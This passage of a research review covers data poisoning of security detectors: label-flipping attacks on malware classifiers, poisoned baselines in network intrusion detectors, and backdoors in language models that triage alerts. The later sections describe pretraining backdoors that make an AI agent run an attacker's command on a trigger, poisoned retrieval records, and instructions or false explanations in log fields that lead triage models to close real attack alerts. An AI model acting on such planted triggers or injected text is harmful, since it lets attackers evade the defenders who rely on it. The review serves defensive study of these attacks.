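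At a 1% false positive rate, the filter made little difference against 100 variants of TikTok, and the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time on every detector. At 0.1%, the filter stopped the attack on the boosted trees but lowered their recall by 17 points, and the attack's success rate on the neural network rose from 30% to 80%. The filter probably failed because the variants are one another's nearest neighbours. Each variant and the records around it have false labels, so the filter finds no disagreement.

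The smaller attack might be easier to filter out. With only five variants, each has at most four others among its eleven nearest neighbors, which is not a majority. Lan and colleagues tested only 100 variants, so it is unknown whether the filter would catch five. Even if it did, a team would have to accept lower recall on clean data.

### Flipping labels in both directions

AndroVenom can only make harmless software look malicious. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, Bi-Iocane, that also aims to get malware labelled harmless. The attacker only needs to be able to submit files to antivirus engines and see the verdicts, and doesn't need to know anything about the detector that will later train on the files.

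The researchers ran 13 antivirus engines on their own machines, including Microsoft Defender and Kaspersky. Very small changes to malicious files made the engines classify them as harmless in 91% of attempts on average, and in 83% for Defender, the most resistant of the 13. The researchers also found changes that made ten of the engines flag harmless files as malicious, with an average success rate of 86%. They found no such changes for ESET, F-Prot or Avira within the search limits.

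They then trained eight detectors on about 241,000 Windows programs, split into training, validation and test sets. One detector learns from the EMBER features, two from a file's raw bytes, and the others from the file's structure, its sequence of instructions, a graph of its functions, or an image made from its bytes. The targets were 60 files, 30 malicious and 30 harmless, that all the clean detectors classified correctly. For each target, the researchers added 5 to 100 near-copies with the wrong label to the training set and retrained the detectors.

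| Poisoned copies per target | Share of training data, one target | Share of training data, all 60 targets | Success with Defender's labels | Success with 13 engines' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

The headline attack success rate is 92.08%, with 0.06% of the training data poisoned per target. But the researchers attacked all 60 targets at once, so 3.7% of the detectors' training data was poisoned. The result therefore doesn't show that poisoning 0.06% of a training set gives a 92% success rate. A separate experiment comes closer to showing this. It attacked one file at a time, first the WannaCry ransomware and then Kaspersky's own scanning program, and 100 copies were enough to fool all eight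 detectors in both cases. This is strong evidence that few copies are needed per target, though it comes from only two files.

The results were also less stable than the averages suggest. Under the 13-engine labels, one of the raw-byte detectors misclassified 97% of the targets with 25 copies per target, 70% with 50 and 87% with 100. More poison should not help the defender, so these differences are probably due to chance variation between training runs.

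Poisoning barely changed scores on the clean test set. The eight detectors had an average F1 score of 97.43% before poisoning, and that average fell by at most 0.15 points in any attack setting. One raw-byte detector lost 0.4 points. But an F1 score measures a detector at a single threshold, and in the Android experiments the losses were usually larger at a 0.1% false positive rate than at 1%. The F1 scores therefore can't rule out some damage at the low false positive rates that security teams use.

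Yang, Wang and colleagues tested six defences against the strongest version of the attack. Five removed the 5% of files in each class that looked most suspicious. The sixth split the data into five parts, trained a model on each and combined the models' predictions by vote. With labels from 13 engines, the attack's success rate fell from 92% to 82–87%. With Defender's labels alone, it fell from 98% to 89–93%.

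Removing the most suspicious 5% of each class could have eliminated all the poison, since each class held roughly 3,000 poisoned files and 5% of a class is more than 4,000. The filters evidently removed mostly ordinary files instead. A few combinations of filter and detector did better. One filter cut the attack's success rate against an image-based detector from 100% to 55%, but the attack on another image-based detector was slightly more successful after the same filtering.

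The 13-engine experiment counted a file as harmless only if none of the engines flagged it, so malware had to evade all 13 to be mislabeled as harmless. Getting a harmless file mislabeled as malware took only one detection, which is easier than under the four- or five-engine rules that many datasets use.

VirusTotal, with its 70 or so engines, was the more realistic test, and there the attack succeeded only in making harmless files look malicious. Thirty altered harmless files went from no detections to an average of 25.9, enough for a malicious label in most datasets. Thirty altered malicious files fell from an average of 52.4 detections to 29.4, which would still count as malware under EMBER2024's rules. The researchers estimate that changes aimed at all 70 engines would remain small, but they have not shown that a malicious file changed this way would be labeled harmless. The malware-to-harmless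 attack has been proven against one engine and a panel of 13, but not against VirusTotal, which most dataset builders use. A team that takes its labels from a single product is therefore more vulnerable than one that uses VirusTotal.

Under the original EMBER's rule, malware with 29 detections falls short of the 40 needed for a malicious label but is not clean either, so the team would probably discard it. The attacker would have removed a correct example rather than planted a false label.

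### Why the engines and the detector disagree

Both attacks exploit the same weakness. An antivirus engine that labels files in bulk relies heavily on signatures, so one recognisable fragment can decide its verdict. A trained detector bases its score on a summary of the whole file, in which a fragment that size may count for almost nothing. Write φ(x) for the features that the detector computes from a file x, and y(x) for the label that the engines give it. The attacker looks for an altered file x′ for which:

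φ(x′) ≈ φ(x), but y(x′) ≠ y(x)

The training record doesn't include the reason for the new label. It looks like x but has the opposite label, so the detector can reduce its training error on that record only by also changing its score for x. This is why the detector misclassifies the unaltered TikTok and WannaCry. These attacks therefore differ from a backdoor, which requires the attacker to put a trigger into each file.

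In AndroVenom, the three feature sets entirely leave out the part of the app that the engines react to. Lan and colleagues suggest adding that part to the features, which would help against their own attack, but the results for Bi-Iocane suggest that it wouldn't work in general. The two raw-byte detectors received the altered bytes as input, and the attack still succeeded on 88% and 87% of the targets at the highest setting. Protection depends on how much weight a detector gives the evidence, and a handful of bytes in a file of several hundred thousand gets very little.

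A large enough model might learn to tell the altered copies from the original and so label both correctly, and there is slight evidence of this in the data. Harmless targets were harder to attack under the 13-engine labels, at 87.5% success, than under Defender's, at 97.5%. Yang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger changes in those files, which combined material aimed at several engines and made the copies easier to distinguish from the original. If they are right, every additional engine that an attacker must fool makes the poison a little weaker, though a drop of ten percentage points offers little protection.

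Clean-label backdoors use correct labels, but they also depend on a trigger that affects the detector without affecting the antivirus engine that labels its training files. When Severi and colleagues scanned their altered harmless files with two commercial antivirus products, the trigger did not change any file's label, yet it strongly influenced the detector trained on those labels.

Counting more engines helps only to the extent that they use different evidence. *AndroTruth* (2025), an Android dataset with labels taken from experts' technical reports, documents "misleading consensus", in which automated labelling tools agree on the wrong family for a piece of malware. These errors occur without an attacker and concern the malware's family, not whether a file is harmful, but they show that agreement among such tools can't replace a check by other means.

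Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend such checks, for instance running a file in an isolated environment, when a sample's detection count is near the threshold or its label changes abruptly. Checking only samples near the threshold would have missed the harmless files they altered, which averaged nearly 26 detections when four or five were enough to reach it. Those files stand out instead because each is almost identical to a file that no engine flags.

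## How does poisoned traffic blind a network intrusion detector?

An intrusion detector usually receives traffic as summaries, whereas a malware detector trains on files as uploaded. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) studied a common arrangement in which the monitoring program Zeek writes a log line for each connection, and other software groups the lines by 30-second window, internal machine and destination port. Each group becomes one training record containing connection counts and the total, smallest and largest numbers of packets and bytes.

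The attacker can add connections but can't delete anyone else's, so they can only raise totals. But one sender can influence many records, because their traffic becomes part of every window in which they send something. They also don't have to fool an antivirus engine, since traffic often enters the training set as harmless because nothing flagged it.

Many network detectors learn a baseline, a description of what is normal on their network, instead of learning from examples of attacks. They raise an alert when traffic departs from that baseline.

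### A threshold that drifts

Normal traffic changes over time, so a team has to retrain its baseline regularly, often every week. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines how an attacker can exploit this retraining and presents a defence. A much simpler detector than the one it studies shows how the threshold moves.

Suppose a link carries 100 megabytes in every five-minute interval. The detector raises an alert when an interval exceeds the training average by more than 20 megabytes, so its threshold starts at 120. Every week it retrains on those intervals of the past week that raised no alert. The attacker is planning a burst that will bring an interval to 190 megabytes. To prepare, they fill a share p of each week's intervals to just under the current threshold. If the old average is m, the new one is:

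m′ = (1 − p) × 100 + p × (m + 20)

| Retraining round | Threshold, 20% of intervals filled | Threshold, 50% filled | Threshold, all filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 124 | 130 | 140 |
| 2 | 124.8 | 135 | 160 |
| 3 | 125.0 | 137.5 | 180 |
| 4 | 125.0 | 138.8 | 200 |

When the attacker fills only some of the intervals, the ordinary ones keep the average down. The threshold cannot rise by more than 20p / (1 − p) megabytes, where p is the attacker's share of the intervals. That limit is 5 megabytes for a 20% share and 20 for a 50% share. When the attacker fills every interval, the threshold can rise without limit, and the burst passes unnoticed after the fourth round. An attacker can reach every interval by transmitting around the clock, whereas someone who poisons a collection of files will rarely control all of it. This takes a lot of traffic, though. By the fourth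 week the attacker is adding 80 megabytes to each interval to prepare for a burst of 90.

Keeping old data makes the attack harder. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, analysed a detector with a fixed margin around its average that never discards a training record. If it starts with N clean records, an attacker who wants to shift it by d margins must add at least this many:

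N × (e^d − 1)

That holds even if every new record comes from the attacker. In the example, the threshold has to move 70 megabytes, or 3.5 margins, so a detector that began with one week of clean data would need at least 32 weeks of poisoned data. But the detector would also respond more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic, which is why Nelson considers it much less useful.

### A flood hidden in a backbone network

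The detector in *Antidote* looks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, on a backbone network that connects cities. The operator can't directly measure how much traffic travels from each entry point to each exit, only the total volume on each link, where many of these streams mix.

The detector relies on principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few directions in which data vary most. On Abilene, a US research backbone with 12 nodes, it takes 54 link measurements every five minutes, and four directions account for most of the ordinary rise and fall. Let x be the list of measurements, c their average in the training data, and V a matrix whose columns are the four directions. The detector raises an alert when:

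‖(I − VVᵀ)(x − c)‖² > q

The left side measures the traffic that the four directions can't account for, and q is the threshold. If an attacker adds traffic of strongly varying volume along one route, PCA picks up the new variation and one of the four directions tilts towards that route. A later flood along the same route leaves less traffic unexplained.

This takes far less effort than pushing up an average. In Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, the clean detector missed 4% of floods. One week of extra traffic, averaging 4% of the volume on the links along the route, doubled the miss rate, and 10% extra raised it to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the volume gradually, by 5% a week, half of the floods escaped detection after three weeks.

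The attacker in these experiments controls one entry point to the backbone, through either a router or customers' machines there. For the one-week figures, the attacker could also see how much traffic was entering there. Falsified data can have a similar effect without an attacker. Nelson notes that earlier research found routing outages could distort the same kind of baseline.

Keeping more than four directions did not protect the detector. The *Antidote* defence replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the measurements from their median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the variance is 1,522 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Changing the 100 to 5 cuts the variance to 2 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1, because a few extreme values have little influence on it. The defence also assumes that large deviations are fairly common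 when it sets its threshold.

According to Nelson, the new detector performed almost as well as the old one on clean traffic. Moderate poisoning brought the old one close to random guessing but did much less damage to the new one. However, a median resists extreme values only while they are a minority, so it would offer little protection against the attack in the last column of the table above, which alters every interval.

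### Backdoors planted through harmless traffic

Other network detectors learn from labelled attacks. Severi and colleagues tested whether a clean-label backdoor, the kind Severi had earlier planted in malware detectors, would work on them. Their attacker controls a machine on the monitored network and uses it to produce harmless traffic containing the trigger, a particular set of connections. After the detector is retrained on this traffic, the attacker adds the same connections to botnet traffic.

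The main experiment used about nine million connections from a university network where researchers had recorded a botnet. Harmless records vastly outnumbered malicious ones, so accuracy was nearly useless as a measure. Before any poisoning, boosted trees and a neural network both had 99.9% accuracy but missed 7.5% and 11.3% of the botnet records, respectively.

With a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, the attack success rate against the boosted trees reached 70% in the attacker's better runs, and at 1% it reached 95%. The neural network was more resistant, with success rates between about 40% and a little over 70% depending on how the researchers built the trigger. The attacker didn't have to query the detector, because guessing its important features from a small sample of similar traffic worked at least as well on average.

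The F1 score on clean traffic changed by less than 3.7 points on average. A drop near that limit would be much larger than the losses in the malware experiments, and a team that compared successive versions of its detector on trusted traffic might well notice it. But the team might not suspect poisoning, because the poisoned training traffic differed less from the clean training traffic than one recording period on this network differed from another. A standard tool for finding unusual records, trained on clean data, barely helped identify the poisoned traffic.

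The choice of features made more difference than the choice of model. Severi and colleagues also trained the neural network on features from an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress blocks of 100 connections and reconstruct them. The attack then succeeded only 1.3% of the time at a poisoning ratio of 0.5% and 6.6% of the time at 1%. Its success rate reached 63% only at a ratio of 10%, even though the trigger filled half of each block.

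*PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) uses traffic recorded from a simulated industrial pump and nine internet-connected devices. In most tests, the attacker controls one device, supplies only harmless traffic, and knows which features the detector uses but not its design. The detector is a neural network that receives 115 running statistics about packet sizes, counts and timing.

At a poisoning ratio of 2%, the poisoning succeeded 78% to 98% of the time for four kinds of attack against the pump. On the devices, it succeeded at least 92% of the time for three kinds of attack but only 39% for the Mirai botnet, perhaps because that recording was small and each device contributed few packets. Detectors that used only packet-size features were the easiest to fool. In a separate test with 10% of the data poisoned, every network design stayed at least 99% accurate on traffic without the trigger.

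The study's abstract claims that a poisoning ratio of 1% or less is enough, but the main results are for 2%. The success rate also includes any triggered attacks that a clean detector would have missed. Extra packets change an attack's statistics whether or not anyone has poisoned the training data, so part of the effect could be ordinary evasion. Chathoth and Lee also found that raising the poisoning ratio had only a limited influence on success. This could be because the trigger alone helps some attacks evade detection, or because the backdoor already works at a low ratio.

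### Which models break depends on the attack

Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, compared four models on three public datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices. They flipped labels, injected extreme values, added artificial outliers, and changed the features of malicious records to resemble those of harmless ones.

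Flipped labels did the most damage, reducing accuracy by up to 40%. They affected logistic regression and the neural network most, and random forests and boosted trees less. Disguised features greatly degraded the two weaker models on one dataset, CICIoT2023, but made little difference on the other two. The artificial outliers were mostly harmless.

The study doesn't report its poisoning ratios, so the 40% is little help in estimating how much work an attacker would have to do. Its accuracy figures can also mislead. On clean CICIoT2023 data, which covers 33 types of attack, the random forest had an accuracy of 99.3% but an F1 score of only 74.2%, which suggests it already handled some of the rarer types badly.

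Boosted trees were among the strongest models in this comparison but the weaker of the two in the backdoor study by Severi and colleagues. These results can both be right, because a tree splits the data at particular values and can therefore isolate a small, consistent group of records and classify it separately. Records that carry a backdoor trigger form such a group, while scattered errors do not and mostly cancel out. In the malware experiments, boosted trees likewise coped well with random mislabelling but not with a few false variants of TikTok. Choosing boosted trees because they tolerate noisy labels therefore does not protect a team against a backdoor.

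### Firewall rules learned from visitors

The web firewall in *WAPP* learns which values each form field normally receives and blocks everything else. After about five poisoned requests, its login rule broke and admitted half of the ten test attacks. At poisoning ratios of 1% and above, it admitted all ten. The rule blocked no legitimate logins at any of these levels, so no user would have complained. A comment field admitted three attacks in ten even without poisoning, because ordinary comments contain the same punctuation as the attacks.

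One possible remedy is to learn only from trustworthy visitors, and the researchers tried seven filters meant to do this. The experiment used 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned records. The learned rules admitted 35% of attacks with no filter and 9% with all seven. The study combines this rate with the share of contaminated rules into a resilience score, which rose from 53% to 90%.

The filter that contributed most to that gain allowed a special character in a field only if at least 90% of the recorded values contained it. Removing it from the full set of filters lowered the score to 77%. Visitor checks produced less than half of the gain. Requiring at least 50 different network addresses before learning a rule raised the score only to 57%, and limiting how much each address could contribute had no effect. A simulated attacker got past the visitor checks by spreading the poison over 60 addresses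 and more than 12 hours, but the character they wanted to smuggle in never appeared in more than half of the values, too few to pass the character filter.

The protection was expensive. With the default defence in place, the login and comment fields admitted no attacks even at 10% poisoning, but the firewall blocked 12 of 15 legitimate logins and every legitimate comment. In a later test on usernames, lowering the requirement from 90% to 10% ended the false alarms, and the rule still blocked all 13 real attacks. The lower figure also makes poisoning easier. Suppose a character appears in a share u of legitimate values, and the filter admits it at a share f. An attacker whose every request contains it then needs this share of the traffic:

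p = (f − u) / (1 − u)

If 5% of legitimate values contain a character, the attacker would need to send about 89% of the traffic under the strict setting and about 5% under the loose one. On a quiet login page, 5% may be a few dozen requests.

### From recordings to a working network

Each of these studies gives the attacker a different kind of access, and this affects how far its results carry over.

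| Study | Traffic | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein and colleagues | Recordings from a working backbone | Control of one entry point, and weeks of patience for the slow attack |
| Severi and colleagues | Public recordings, including a botnet on a university network | A machine whose traffic counts as harmless, and a sample of similar labelled traffic |
| Chathoth and Lee | A simulated pump and nine devices | Usually one device, and knowledge of the features |
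| Wulnye and colleagues | Three public datasets | For flipped labels, a way to change the stored labels or corrupt their source |
| *WAPP* | Three test web applications | Requests that the existing firewall rules let through |

Flipping labels at random requires the most privileged access, and an attacker with that access could probably do something more useful. The firewall attack requires the least privileged access, but it assumes that the poisoned requests get past the existing rules. This is plausible, since 5 of the 11 disguised attacks the researchers tried got past a widely used rule set at its recommended setting.

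Both backdoor studies added the poison to recorded traffic, and an attacker would have less control over the result on a live network. Severi and colleagues point out that related connections may fall into different time windows, and that some of the traffic their software generated might break the rules of TCP, the protocol that manages most internet connections. Public traffic datasets also contain labelling errors, which make the clean and poisoned scores less reliable. An accuracy of 99% can still mean far too many false alarms on a busy network, and a team that raised its threshold to avoid them would have a different detector from the one in the experiment.

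A large network also makes the attacker's job harder if the detector pools everyone's traffic. One device out of nine can easily supply 2% of the training data. Among 5,000 similar devices, one would supply about 0.02%, so to reach 2% the attacker would need a hundred of them, or one that sent about a hundred times as much traffic as the others and attracted attention. A low poisoning ratio doesn't guarantee safety, however, since researchers at Thales have studied backdoors at 0.001%.

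Many detectors learn each baseline from only part of the traffic. The firewall learns a separate rule for each form field, and the backbone attack succeeds by concentrating on one route. An attacker who sends an insignificant share of a company's traffic can still supply a large share of the data a detector uses to learn about one rarely used server.

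## How does false data mislead a language model that sorts alerts?

Unlike the detectors described so far, a language model that triages alerts works on text, and the attacker may have written some of it.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a typical design in a simulated company. Ordinary detectors produce signals, and software combines those about one person, device or program into a single alert. The language model receives the alert, up to 25 of the log events behind it, and background facts such as who owns the device. It returns a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of the events it relied on. If the verdict is "benign" and the confidence is at least 0.7, the system closes the alert without an analyst seeing it. In other designs, the model first looks up similar past cases in a retrieval store or searches the company's logs for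 more evidence.

False data can enter such a system in three places, and only false training data changes the model itself.

| Place | What the attacker has to reach | How long the damage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web text that a developer collects, or the past alerts that a team trains on | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Retrieval store | A feed, ticket or report that the system indexes | Until someone finds and removes the record |
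| Evidence attached to the alert | Log fields that record what the attacker typed or ran | That alert only, unless the system saves the verdict as a past case |

### The 250-document finding

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it from the public web. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, using smaller sets of examples that they choose. A security team may then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the team's own past alerts.

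In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reported the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining up to that time. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

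Gibberish is easy to measure, because it is hard to predict. For a text of n words or word pieces, to which a model gives the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is:

exp(−(1/n) × (log p₁ + … + log pₙ))

The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means that each next word was about as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely options. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

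The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'. As in the toy detector described earlier, the number of planted records mattered, not their share. A likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they don't counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that general loss of quality, by contrast, grows with the poisoned share of the data, roughly as a power law.

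Few security teams pretrain a model, but many could fine-tune one. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, this time planting a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Whether the attack worked again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A team therefore can't rely on a large archive of genuine alerts to cancel the effect of a few planted ones.

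### Does a planted rule survive post-training?

A model that produces gibberish is of little use to an attacker who wants an alert closed, because the system would probably fail to find a verdict in the answer and an analyst would look at the alert. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

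In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in public comments would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the crawled pages they examined. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the developer's filters. At these rates, an attempt on a randomly chosen page would succeed about 0.13% of the time, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. Automated posting could cover that many pages.

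The researchers then planted a preference for one company over a competitor and post-trained the models on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoned pretraining data. They planted a rule that made an AI agent run the attacker's command when a trigger appeared in its input, then trained the agent on clean data in three further steps. About 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the pretraining text, contained the rule. When the trigger was ordinary text that users' own requests would contain, the attack succeeded on 13% of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for 1.7 billion and 93% for 4 billion. A prompt counted as a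 success if the agent ran the command in any of 32 attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower.

In another of their settings, which is more relevant to alert triage, the attacker placed a rare trigger in material that the agent read during a task, such as a ticket or part of a log. The attack succeeded 10.5% of the time against the largest model. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, it succeeded 1.4% of the time. In both settings, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

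The two studies may have found different effects of model size because they planted different things. Ordinary post-training conversations can easily shift a mild preference between companies, but they leave a rule about a particular trigger unchanged. Neither study tested models above 4 billion parameters, so their results don't settle what happens in much larger commercial models. None of this work planted a rule to close attack alerts. The figure of 250 documents shows that a huge training set doesn't protect a model by dilution, but it isn't an estimate of how many documents would make a triage system miss attacks. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that planting an action that is useful to an attacker and survives post-training takes far more.

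### Past cases with the wrong label

An attacker who can write to the store of records that a language model consults can mislead the model without changing it. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues built a system called RAG-IDS to study this, described in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026). The system writes a short description of each network flow and converts that into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It then retrieves the five most similar records from a store of 2,000 labelled flows, and a language model with 7 billion parameters uses them to decide whether the new flow is harmless or belongs to one of nine types of attack.

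The poisoned records described real attacks but carried the label "benign". When a similar attack arrives, these records are among its closest matches, so the model receives false evidence that such traffic was harmless before.

The main defence checks whether a record's label fits its position. From clean data, the system computes the centre of each class, meaning the average embedding of its records. If a record lies closest to the centre of a class other than the one on its label, it receives the penalty:

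(d_label − d_nearest) / d_label

Here d_label is a record's distance from the centre of its labelled class, and d_nearest is its distance from the closest class centre. A record labelled "benign" that lies 0.8 from the benign centre and 0.5 from the centre of an attack class gets a penalty of 0.375. The system subtracts 0.3 times the penalty from the record's similarity score, so the record moves down the ranking but stays in the store. Two other checks lower the scores of records that hardly resemble the new flow or that seem to contain instructions.

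The researchers measured performance on 499 flows by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the ten classes. They define recovery as the defended system's score divided by the undefended system's score on a clean store. The last two columns show each system's score divided by that clean-store score.

| Poisoned records | Macro-F1, no defence | Macro-F1, defence | Share of clean score, no defence | Share of clean score, defence (recovery) |
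|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Recovery, the share of its clean score that the defended system keeps, falls from 1.0 at 1% poisoning to 0.57 at 30%. The undefended system kept 62% of its clean score at 30%, so the defence made things slightly worse. It did not help at any poisoning level from 5% upwards. Apurba and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that reordering the records also pushes useful ones out of the top five.

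The clean system was also weak. On the same 499 flows, XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree program, scored 0.678, while RAG-IDS scored 0.270. In a separate test with 200 flows, the five retrieved records included one of the right class only 19% of the time. Five records picked at random from a store with ten equally large classes would include one about 41% of the time. Because retrieval was this poor, it is hard to tell how poisoning, or a defence against it, would affect a system that worked well.

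The label check is sensible, and it may work better with embeddings that separate the classes. However, the team needs clean records to compute the centres, and it may not have them if an attacker has already tampered with the data. The check also can't catch a record whose description fits its false label, such as one an attacker has worded to resemble harmless traffic.

Adding one or two poisoned records did not change the score in this experiment. That is reassuring about availability attacks, but the score is an average over 499 flows from ten classes, and a targeted attack would concern only one of them. The model reads five records per lookup, so an attacker who could place three very close to their own future traffic would control most of what the model reads about it.

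The number of records also mattered when the researchers hid an instruction in one of them. The instruction changed the model's verdict in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases when the model also read four clean records, and in 35% to 55% when it read only the planted record. In the single-record cases, the defence had no effect because there was no other record to move ahead of the planted one.

### Counting the attacks that a model closes

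If a triage model escalates a harmless alert, an analyst loses a few minutes. If it closes a real one, probably nobody will look at it again. The number to watch is therefore the share of real attack alerts that the model closes:

wrongly closed share = real attack alerts closed / all real attack alerts

This is 1 minus the recall, and accuracy can hide it almost completely when most alerts are false.

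Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues reported encouraging results in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (March 2026). They gave several models 100 network alerts, half of them real attacks, and tools to analyse the traffic. GPT-5 correctly identified all 50 false alarms and 48 of the 50 attacks. In a second set of 30 false alarms and five attacks, it again recognised every false alarm but closed the alert for one attack.

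In one simulated two-day run in Canale's study of November 2026, the detectors raised 59 alerts that showed the model part of an attack. Gemini 4 closed 21 of them, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 31. Both also closed about 90% of the false alarms, which fell from 32.7 a day to around three. The share of the remaining alerts that were real rose from 57% to 88%, so a team that measured only the quality of the alerts reaching its analysts would have concluded that the model was working well.

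One attack can raise several alerts, and analysts may still catch it if any of them stays in their queue. Canale therefore also counted the attacks that had no alerts left in the queue. Of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found, 12 had none left after Gemini 4 sorted the alerts, and 17 had none left after flash-lite did.

A month earlier, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, had tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack on a small company network. The model got only the alert and had to search the logs for everything else. The researchers tried five common ways of organising its work, and with each one the model closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

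| Evaluation | Evidence the model starts with | Model | Real attack alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajodia and colleagues, first set | The relevant traffic | GPT-5 | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Jajodia and colleagues, second set | The relevant traffic | GPT-5 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Canale | Up to 25 events and background facts | Gemini 4 | 21 of 59 (36%) |
| Canale | Up to 25 events and background facts | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 31 of 59 (53%) |
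| Tsegai and colleagues, best of five methods | The alert alone | GPT-4.1 | 91 of 225 (40%) |

### Why the results differ so much

The equal mix of real and false alerts can't explain the gap. It affects accuracy, but the share of real attacks that a model closes depends only on the real alerts. Model progress doesn't explain the gap either, because Gemini 4 is newer than GPT-5. Chance plays some part. GPT-5 had two misses in 50, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%, but even 13% is far below 36%.

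The differences between the attacks explain more. Jajodia and colleagues used recordings of floods, password guessing, scans and botnets, which are usually conspicuous in network traffic, and gave the model the part of the recording that contained the answer. In Canale's simulation, an attack might be a stolen login that turns up in several systems, or an employee who misuses legitimate access. Each event looks ordinary by itself, and real emergencies and software launches produce similar events. The models classified real evidence of an attack as harmless, but no answer cited an event that was missing from the material.

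A search that returns nothing is especially dangerous when a model has to find the evidence itself. Tsegai and colleagues examined the searches behind each verdict and found that with ReAct, a widely used method in which each search result guides the next step, the model closed 30.3% of attack alerts if at least one search had returned records and 98.6% if none had. An empty result may only mean the model searched for the wrong name or hour. A log source that has stopped recording would look the same to the model, so a simple technical fault could lead it to close real alerts.

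Asking the model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which uses three copies of the model. The first gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. The second, which is given the evidence but not the first one's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. The third makes the final decision, and it may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the search has been thorough. With the same GPT-4.1, the share of attack alerts closed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%. AIDA sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five ordinary methods.

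This is a large improvement from a change in procedure alone, but the test was narrow. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about failed web requests, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A fixed instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Many of the attack alerts also concerned someone scanning a website for weaknesses, which is so common that some analysts might have closed them too.

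### Evidence that contains a false explanation

None of these results involved a deliberate attempt to fool the model. But attackers control some of the text in alerts, and Canale measured what happens when they use it to mislead the model. Plain instructions to the model rarely worked. In a paired comparison, they caused flash-lite to close one additional case and Gemini 4 to close no additional cases.

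False explanations worked better. An automated attacker filled the fields it controlled with claims that made the activity sound like routine work, saw whether the alert was closed, and tried again. Of the attacks it would otherwise have escalated, flash-lite closed 22% after the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 17% after the first attempt and no more after three further attempts. These percentages are based on only about 27 attacks for flash-lite and 24 for Gemini 4. The single-attempt results are more realistic because most real attackers can't see whether an analyst received the alert.

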